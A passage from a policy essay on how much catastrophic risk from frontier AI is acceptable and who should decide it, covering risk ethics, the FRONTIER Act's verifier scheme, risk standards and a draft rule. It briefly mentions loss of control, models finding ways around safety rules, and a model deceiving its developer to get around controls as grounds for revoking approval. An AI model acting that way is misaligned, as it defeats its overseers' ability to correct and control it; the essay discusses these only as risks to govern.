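That premise mainly supports an outside check on the risk estimate. The first two premises instead support having someone other than the developer choose the acceptable level of risk. The developer has no special knowledge of how much danger other people should accept, but it knows more than anyone else about its model, so it should still produce most of the evidence.

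### What would make the imposition fair

In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Hansson presumes that nobody may expose another person to risk, but allows an exception if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic is the usual example. Each driver endangers the others, but each may also drive, and nearly everyone gains from having roads. This test is stricter than weighing total benefits against total harms, because a large gain to other people does not justify the risk to someone who gains nothing.

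Frontier AI probably fails this test today for a subsistence farmer who gains little from it and imposes no comparable risk on anyone. It could come closer to passing if developers or governments shared the gains widely. The result also depends on what counts as the system. A developer could argue that the farmer benefits from modern technology as a whole, including vaccines, and that AI is part of it. Almost any risk would pass if the system were defined that broadly, so a regulator should count only the benefits of frontier AI.

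Hansson and Hélène Hermansson also proposed examining any risk by asking who bears it, who benefits and who decides. They ask, among other things, whether the people exposed have the relevant information and whether the decision-maker gains from their exposure. A developer that sets its own criterion both decides and benefits, and the public seldom sees its figures. Government involvement does not guarantee openness either. According to the Center for American Progress (2026), the Trump administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models in early August but declined to make it public.

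Under *contractualism*, the moral theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an action is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Contractualists compare individual complaints one at a time and do not add many people's small gains into one large gain. They disagree about what to compare when an action creates only a chance of harm.

Johann Frick illustrates the problem in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The *ex ante* view compares each child's prospects beforehand, and by that standard the second vaccine may be better for everyone. The *ex post* view compares outcomes. Under the second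 vaccine about 1,000 children will die, and each has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick defends the ex ante view. On the ex post view, it is hard to explain why airlines may fly over houses, since a falling aircraft will eventually kill someone whose complaint outweighs the inconvenience to any passenger of not flying.

On the ex ante view, a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of extinction reduces the life expectancy of a person with 40 years left by about three and a half hours for each year of risk. Someone whose yearly benefit from AI outweighs that loss has no complaint on this ground. At a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the reduction is about two weeks. The person who gains least determines how much risk is acceptable, so a developer cannot justify more risk by making its richest customers richer.

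However, the ex ante view cannot replace a limit on societal risk. Like a limit on individual risk, it treats many separate small dangers the same as one event that could kill everyone.

### Dividing the decision

Existing arrangements divide the decision in different ways:

| | Who sets the acceptable level | Who estimates the risk | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation and nuclear power | The regulator | The company, subject to the regulator's review | The regulator |
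| Higher-risk medical devices in Europe | The manufacturer, within the law's general test | The manufacturer, subject to a notified body's review | The notified body or a national authority |
| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | Congress in general terms, with thresholds from the developer | The developer and a licensed verifier | The developer, or the Secretary of Commerce if the risk is imminent |

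Aviation comes closest to what the four premises support, but a strict limit does not help if the company misjudges which failures the limit covers. Boeing classified a malfunction of the 737 MAX's new flight-control software as less than catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes involving the software, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

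European device makers choose and pay their notified bodies. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland audited the quality system of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud only in 2010. The European Court of Justice later held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, but had to act on signs that something was wrong.

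*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were far less likely to report false compliance, and the factories cut their pollution. This is good evidence that assessors give favourable estimates when they have an incentive to, and it shows that a regulator can weaken that incentive without doing every assessment itself. Rechecking would work less well for AI, because estimating the risk from a model is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney.

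### The dispute over licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organizations. Under the US House text of July 2026, a verifier applying for a licence must submit a plan describing its tests and methods. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find every element of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the verifier assesses meet the bill's benefit-risk standard. The largest developers must retain a verifier and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier reports at least every six months and also covers the developer's internal use of its models.

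In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that developers would still perform the cost-benefit analysis and decide whether to release a dangerous model, despite their strong incentive to release it. ARI credited the bill for letting the government halt deployment.

Supporters answer that the verifiers are accountable. Fathom, a nonprofit that helped develop the idea of independent verification, says the bill sets one public standard and holds both developers and verifiers to it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that verifiers would compete on quality and risk losing their licences for biased or shoddy work. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which government sets the goals and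 licensed private regulators compete to achieve them.

The bill's text supports ARI on the release decision. A developer's framework must describe how the developer sets its risk thresholds and decides whether to deploy a model, but nothing in the bill requires a verifier to approve the release first. ARI is less accurate about the cost-benefit analysis, because for the largest developers a verifier would judge whether benefits outweigh risk. ARI's objection fully applies to smaller developers that still count as "large", because they would need only an auditor to check that they follow their own framework.

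Suppose a verifier finds that a model's risks outweigh its benefits and recommends a new filter. The developer has 14 days to say how it will respond, and it says it will do nothing. Within another seven days, the verifier gives its opinion that this is inadequate. By day 30, the developer must send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original report. The Under Secretary can then order another assessment, but the bill has no penalty for refusing the filter. The developer may get bad publicity, but it can keep selling the model.

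Fathom's claim is therefore right about verifiers and mostly wrong about developers. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified fail the standard, unless the verifier identified the failure and the developer ignored adequate advice. This gives verifiers a good reason to object to unsafe models. The exception shows that the drafters foresaw a developer ignoring its verifier, but they protected the verifier's licence without requiring the developer to comply. Fathom itself asks for government powers to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

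Regulations might supply some of those powers. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase appears among the rules for verifiers and may not apply to developers. The developers' frameworks, for which the Under Secretary sets minimum requirements, offer a more promising route. If those requirements made each developer promise to follow its verifier's recommendations, breaking the promise could cost the developer $1 million a day.

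The competition King describes could also favor lenient verifiers. Developers would choose their verifiers, and King notes that they would avoid slow or expensive ones, but they might avoid strict ones too, as the factories in Gujarat presumably did. The bill calls for conflict-of-interest rules, and *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points to another check, a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry. Having the Under Secretary assign verifiers would be a stronger protection.

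Victims could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Some immunity is reasonable, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any verifier and few firms would take the work without protection. But this much immunity would make losing its licence almost the only penalty for a negligent verifier. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the verifier seriously departed from its plan or its methods became obsolete, even before any harm occurred, but officials would first have to notice the problem.

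King identifies two gaps in coverage. A company needs a verifier only if it passes both a revenue and a spending threshold, so one that spent $10 billion on research before selling anything would not need one. It would also escape the lighter audit, because that tier requires revenue too. The Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold for frontier models but not lower it, even if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

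### Emergency orders

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a new finding. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

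These powers are stronger than those in Anthropic's draft bill, under which the government would have to persuade a judge before it could block a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer can challenge an order in court once it is final, and the judge can overturn it only on limited grounds, such as that the order is arbitrary. But at an earlier hearing within the Commerce Department, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, and the developer doesn't have to prove that its model is safe.

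The Secretary's power to act on a steady yearly risk depends on the word "imminent", which the bill defines to include a "present" risk. The Secretary could argue that a model already on sale presents its risk now, even if the disaster is decades away. A developer would answer that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and most people would read an emergency power more narrowly. Congress could remove the doubt by also letting the Secretary act when a developer fails the ordinary standard and refuses to correct the failure.

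The bill may still change on these points. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

### What surveys can contribute

If the public should have a say in how much risk is acceptable, an obvious start is to ask people. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between two priorities for government. Of these, 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

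That autumn, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI that surpasses humans. It reported that 64% thought such AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, so its choice of questions deserves some caution, but Gallup's result is consistent with these findings.

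Neither survey asked how large a chance of catastrophe people would accept. Someone who wants AI "proven safe" might be satisfied with a yearly risk of one in a million, or might reject any risk at all. The 64% also includes both people who would allow the technology once it is proven safe and people who would never allow it.

People's answers about small probabilities are unreliable, so asking them for a number would not solve the problem. James Hammitt and John Graham found in 1999 that the amount people say they would pay for safety rises much too little as the risk reduction grows. For example, a person might offer $100 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death and $120 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance. The first answer implies a value of $1 million per life, and the second implies $120,000. Presentation also matters, since a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 sounds small but comes to almost 8% over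 80 years.

Surveys are better evidence on questions that don't require people to reason about small probabilities, such as whether companies should make the decision alone. For the limit itself, a government could convene a randomly chosen panel, give its members several days with experts who disagree, and ask them for a figure and their reasons. The panel should include people from other countries, because the danger would extend beyond the United States and both surveys asked only Americans.

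## Which standard could be required of developers

Before a legislature imposes a standard on developers, it has to know whether inspectors could apply it and whether the people at risk would have good reason to accept it. The table compares the five main standards on six tests. AFAP here excludes economic considerations, and balancing means weighing a model's total benefits against its total harms.

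| Test | AFAP | ALARP | Balancing | Fixed limit | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it say when to stop? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it work with poor estimates? | Yes | Partly | No | Only far from the limit | Partly |
| Can an outsider audit it? | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Only with a fixed baseline |
| Does it cap the harm? | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Does it resist self-serving estimates? | Mostly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
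| Is it fair to those exposed without ignoring benefits? | Ignores benefits | Partly | Ignores who bears the risk | Depends on how officials set it | No |

The "partly" entries on auditing reflect different problems. Under AFAP, an inspector can prove a breach by finding a feasible safeguard that the developer left out, but can't prove that the developer has adopted every feasible safeguard. Under ALARP, an inspector can easily check whether the developer follows good practice, but the developer's claimed costs are hard to verify. Under a fixed limit, the developer can't adjust the limit to suit its product, but it can still skew the risk estimate used to show that the product meets the limit.

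Balancing is a poor standard to require because its result depends entirely on two estimates, and the developer has the most influence over both. Marginal risk is also a poor standard, but it is more useful as evidence, because an uplift study with a fixed baseline is one of the few measurements that an outsider can repeat.

Only the fixed limit caps the harm. Below the limit, ALARP is the most workable way to decide how much more a developer must do, because inspectors can start from good practice without estimating any probability. These are reasons to combine the two, as some regulators already do.

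### Existing and proposed combinations

American dam engineers, like British nuclear regulators, combine an upper limit on risk with a duty to keep reducing risk below it. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a collection of numerical limits from engineering codes, includes the dam engineers' chart of yearly failure probability against deaths. Expected deaths per year are constant along the chart's limit line. The collection also quotes the guidance that ALARP now applies "anywhere on the risk portrayal chart", so a dam well below the line must still get a cheap repair.

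For AI, the closest published proposal is *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), which compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. All five industries combine probabilistic analysis, which estimates how likely accidents are, with deterministic analysis, which checks whether a system survives a chosen accident, however unlikely. The paper recommends the same combination for AI, with deterministic requirements for the most severe harms. It also outlines a scheme in which regulators compare developers' risk estimates with a tolerance fixed in advance. It leaves open who should set the tolerance and how much further a developer must reduce risk once its model is within it.

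Other proposals contain some of these parts. The campaign group ControlAI wants national regulators to license frontier developers and to prohibit certain abilities, including unauthorised replication and autonomous self-improvement. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that US Senate negotiators want to pair the duty of care, which requires developers to take precautions, with a government power to block unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in court. As of September, the bill's text was not public, and the senators had not settled how much power the government would have.

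In contrast, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, defined acceptable mitigation by reference to a model's anticipated benefits. The FRONTIER Act kept that approach in July.

### A draft rule

A rule that combined the standards might read:

A public authority sets a limit on catastrophic risk from frontier AI, each model's share of that limit, and the conditions that show a model is within its share. No benefit justifies exceeding that share. Within its share, the developer must still follow recognised good practice and add every further safeguard unless the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. Benefits may be considered only when choosing between options that meet these duties. The developer must prove compliance before training the model, using it internally, releasing it or publishing its weights. Acceptance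 lapses when the model, access to it, or the evidence about it changes materially.

The authority sets the limit because the choice is political. Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote the European Commission's 2000 statement that judging acceptable risk is "an eminently political responsibility". The limit applies to all frontier AI combined, because a separate limit for each model would let the total risk grow with the number of models.

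"Burden" includes any loss of usefulness to users from a safeguard, as well as the developer's money and time. Otherwise the rule could force a developer to block every question about viruses, because doing so would take the company little money or time, even though it would greatly hinder vaccine researchers. The developer would need evidence of any loss to users, as it would of its own spending and time.

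### How a reviewer would apply it

The authority turns the risk limit into conditions that a model either meets or fails. It judges the size of the risk once, as well as it can, when it sets those conditions, so the reviewer never has to decide whether a model's yearly risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues note that US nuclear regulators use risk limits in this indirect way, to work out which safety measures are adequate.

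Deterministic analysis is a model for the conditions. Nuclear regulators choose a list of severe but credible accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe. The operator must show that the reactor's emergency systems would prevent core damage in each of these accidents, even if the worst single failure in those systems happened at the same time. Aircraft makers must likewise show that an airliner can still climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off.

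The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is meant to keep submarine hulls watertight. It certifies a submarine only on "objective quality evidence", meaning facts that someone else can verify by observation, measurement or test. The Navy doesn't accept probability estimates for certification, because nobody can verify them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model could help novices grow dangerous viruses, and its developer wants both to offer it through a monitored service and to publish the weights. The authority requires, among other things, that novices get no useful help even if any single safeguard fails. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the argument for safety, an independent party reviews it, and the decision-makers receive the argument and the review. The reviewer should try to show that the model is unsafe, because people who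 set out to confirm an argument tend to overlook what it leaves out.

The reviewer's testers switch off the filter on users' questions. On the monitored service, a separate system still catches the dangerous requests and staff can close the user's account, so the service meets the condition. Published weights would have no such second safeguard, so publishing them would not meet the condition. The reviewer can approve the service and refuse publication without estimating the chance of an epidemic.

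Next, the reviewer checks good practice, such as protection against theft, and then goes through the safeguards that the developer rejected. One is an identity check for users who ask advanced questions about viruses, which would cost $3 million a year. With a disproportion factor of 10 and a value of $10 million per death averted, the developer must add the check if it prevents more than 0.03 expected deaths a year. The check would meet this condition if it lowered the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10,000 people by more than 3 in a million. The burden of proof is on the developer, who probably can't show that the reduction would be smaller than this.

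When a comparison is closer, a reviewer could use *robust decision making*, a technique from climate planning that Ziosi and colleagues describe. Analysts test each option against many plausible futures instead of one best estimate. The reviewer could check whether a safeguard is worth having under most plausible assumptions about attackers. Ziosi and colleagues caution that such techniques remain largely untested for frontier AI.

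The developer considers benefits last. If admitting only verified researchers is about as safe as blocking all advanced virology, the developer may admit them because that does more good.

The approval then needs clear grounds for lapsing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists "critical safety incidents" that would be good grounds, including theft of the weights, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Giving the model new tools or a new group of users should also count. Because these rules would give a developer a reason not to look for problems, the approval should also expire on a fixed date and outsiders should repeat the tests. Ending an approval has little use once the weights are published, so the reviewer has to account beforehand for whatever people may later do with them.

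### Whether anyone can verify the limit

Critics can object that a limit nobody can verify would either allow every model, if officials accept the developer's word, or ban every model, if they insist on proof.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, observe that the EU's AI Act, the main US risk framework and the Council of Europe's AI convention all require safety, but none defines acceptable risk in numbers or provides a technical method for checking it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a blueprint for federal rules. The blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that do not yet exist, so those methods would have to be developed before the duties could be met.

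The reply is that inspectors check the conditions, which they can verify, instead of the number. This works well for theft and many kinds of misuse, where experts can list the ways safeguards might fail and testers can try them. Levy and Perl propose a statistical certification modelled on aviation, and such statistics could help show how often one safeguard fails. The monitored service in the example passed, which also counters the charge that the limit would be a ban.

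Deterministic analysis works much less well for loss of control. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* explains why it is hard to transfer from nuclear reactors to AI. A reactor has a limited list of credible accidents, but a general-purpose model can behave in too many ways for anyone to list them all. Models can also find ways around a safety rule, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control to see what happens. A model might therefore meet every condition and still exceed its share of the risk.

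The paper nevertheless argues that some harms matter so much that their probability "*must* be zero", and it calls for deterministic proofs against them. It acknowledges that such proofs are not available for today's AI, so a regulator who demanded them now would ban frontier models. A less extreme authority could demand strong evidence instead of proof, accept that its conditions for loss of control rest on expert judgement, and refuse models whose abilities exceed what the tests can assess. The objection is therefore correct about some of the most capable models, and officials should acknowledge that the limit would act as a temporary ban on them.

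Officials who fear this accusation may instead write conditions that every existing model already meets. They can reduce this danger by publishing the conditions before developers report their results and explaining how each condition keeps risk below the limit.

### Lives lost when a regulator refuses

A limit that ignores a model's benefits can cause more deaths than it prevents. In the release decision worked through earlier, the extended British limit ruled out a model that, with both safeguards, would cause an expected 0.5 deaths a year and produce $18 billion of benefits. At $10 million per death averted, those benefits are worth as much as preventing 1,800 deaths. If they were mainly medical, the decision to withhold the model would be very hard to defend to patients.

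Part of the answer is that the authority considers benefits when it sets the limit, before any one company's profits are at stake. The rule also often allows most of the benefit. In the virus example, researchers could still use the model through the monitored service. These points reduce the problem but don't remove it, because some refusals would block a whole model, and people would die whom it could have saved.

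The example suggests that the extended British limit is too strict for accidents of that size. An authority could set a looser limit for disasters from which a society can recover, and rely mainly on ALARP to reduce those risks. It could reserve the strictest limits for harms that might end or permanently cripple civilisation. It should also be able to change the limit, for example if a new model could speed up a vaccine during a pandemic. Any change should be public and apply to every developer, so that a company cannot obtain an exception by promising a cure.

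### Rivals abroad

The most common political objection is that foreign developers won't comply. The country that adopts the rule would then lose its lead and face the same danger anyway. This argument depends on four assumptions:

1. Foreign developers will build equally dangerous models at about the same time, whatever the first country does.
2. Those models will endanger people in the first country as much as domestic models would.
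3. Restraint by the first country will not make other countries more willing to adopt similar rules.
4. The safeguards will slow domestic developers enough to change who leads.

The second assumption is strongest for misuse of downloadable models, because no national law can keep foreign models from attackers. It is weaker for hosted models, because a government can require foreign companies to comply before they sell in its market. That requirement could not cover a foreign company's internal use of its models or a foreign army's models.

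The argument is weakest for accidents and loss of control, where each developer adds a danger of its own. In an invented example, domestic and foreign developers each create a yearly risk of 2 in 1,000, for a total of about 4 in 1,000, and the rule cuts the domestic risk to 0.5 in 1,000. If the foreign risk stays the same, the total falls to 2.5 in 1,000. If foreign developers take the lead and their risk rises to 3 in 1,000, the total is 3.5 in 1,000, still below the original 4. The rule raises the total risk only if the foreign risk rises above 3.5 in 1,000. That could happen if a reckless rival were close behind, so the fourth assumption matters a great deal.

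Many safeguards barely affect who leads in AI development. Protecting model weights against theft even helps the leader, because a rival that steals a model avoids the cost of building it. The competition argument therefore doesn't justify failing to protect weights or to monitor models inside the company. It applies mainly to long delays and limits on what models can do.

The third assumption is uncertain, because if every government waits for the others, none will adopt the rule. Other dangerous industries have partly solved this problem. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* points out that national regulators often enforce standards written by international bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization for airlines and the Basel Committee for banks. ControlAI wants each country to set up a regulator with similar powers. But an airline has to comply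 if it wants to land abroad, while a developer can make its model available abroad by publishing the weights online, without anyone's permission.

These replies show that a national rule would have some use, but not that it would be enough, or that it would be free of risk if a less careful rival were a few months behind. The public authority should decide whether the danger from a rival justifies a looser limit, and should give its reasons, because a developer allowed to decide this for itself would find a reason to cite foreign competition before every release.

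### When the possible loss is everyone

Gross disproportion seems to lose its meaning when a safeguard might prevent human extinction, since almost no cost looks excessive by comparison. Giving extinction a finite value does not help much. If the authority allows a model to pose a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of extinction, the expected loss is 800 deaths a year, or $8 billion at $10 million each. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to spend up to $80 billion a year to remove the risk.

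Under the combined rule, the limit stops a developer from accepting an intolerable risk on the grounds that reducing it would cost too much. But the calculation shows that even the risk the limit permits is large enough for ALARP to require nearly any safeguard. A defender of the rule would therefore be only partly right to say that the limit deals with extinction and leaves ALARP to handle smaller harms.

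The test should become very demanding for the worst harms. The disproportion factor is already meant to rise with the risk, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this suits AI because of its "fat tail". A developer may still refuse a safeguard that doesn't work, creates a comparable danger elsewhere, or takes engineers away from a more effective one. In practice, the shortage of skilled people and time would determine which safeguard comes first, and price would matter little.

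This answer rebuts the charge that the test becomes meaningless, but it means accepting that ALARP comes close to AFAP in such cases. ALARP then shares AFAP's worst problem, which is that waiting another year is always possible. The authority could limit that problem by treating delay as a safeguard only when someone can name the work that developers would do in the meantime, such as repairing a known flaw or finishing a test, and only while that work keeps lowering the risk.

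### When balancing or AFAP would be better

People who want strict rules can also support balancing. Collman and colleagues, who think frontier AI is extremely dangerous, say that a framework should halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. Someone who shares their estimates would find balancing stricter than any limit now in force.

The best remaining defence of balancing is that a limit counts the catastrophes AI might cause but not those it might prevent. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a deadly epidemic but helps health agencies lower the existing chance from 10 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. The total chance falls from 10 to about 6 in 10,000, yet a strict limit on risk from AI could still forbid the model. The authority could amend the combined rule to credit prevented catastrophes, but then every developer would claim to be preventing some.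 Balancing already counts both effects, provided the estimates are right.

A pure balancing rule would be preferable if four conditions held: independent assessors could estimate benefits and harms well enough that plausible errors would rarely reverse the decision; society could recover from the worst outcome; the people at risk would share in the gains; and regulators would make many such decisions, so that gains from some could offset losses from others. These assumptions are reasonable for a diagnostic tool built on a modest model, but at least the first two are doubtful for the most capable general-purpose models. Even where all four hold, the regulator should also test each safeguard separately.

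The best argument for strict AFAP is that regulators can apply it without estimating probabilities or debating costs. Under ALARP, a company with good lawyers and accountants has many chances to argue that a safeguard is too expensive, and a regulator with a small staff may lose those arguments. A simpler, harsher duty could then protect the public better than a well-designed one that officials can't enforce.

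Strict AFAP would be preferable if the risk of extinction from the next models were high, the benefits could wait, safeguards rarely made other dangers worse, and governments could hold foreign developers to the same duty. Under those conditions, it would count in AFAP's favour that it can amount to a ban. Someone who thinks the extinction risk is high but doubts that governments could bind foreign developers has a weaker case for AFAP as a national law, because a domestic ban might let developers who take fewer precautions take the lead.

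SUBSAFE comes closer to strict AFAP than most safety programmes do, and it operates under unusually favourable conditions. The Navy owns the submarines, pays for their safety and loses its own crews if they sink, and no competitor can undercut it by building cheaper ones. Even so, the programme's stated aim is "maximum reasonable assurance", and the Navy sends the submarines to sea with some risk remaining.
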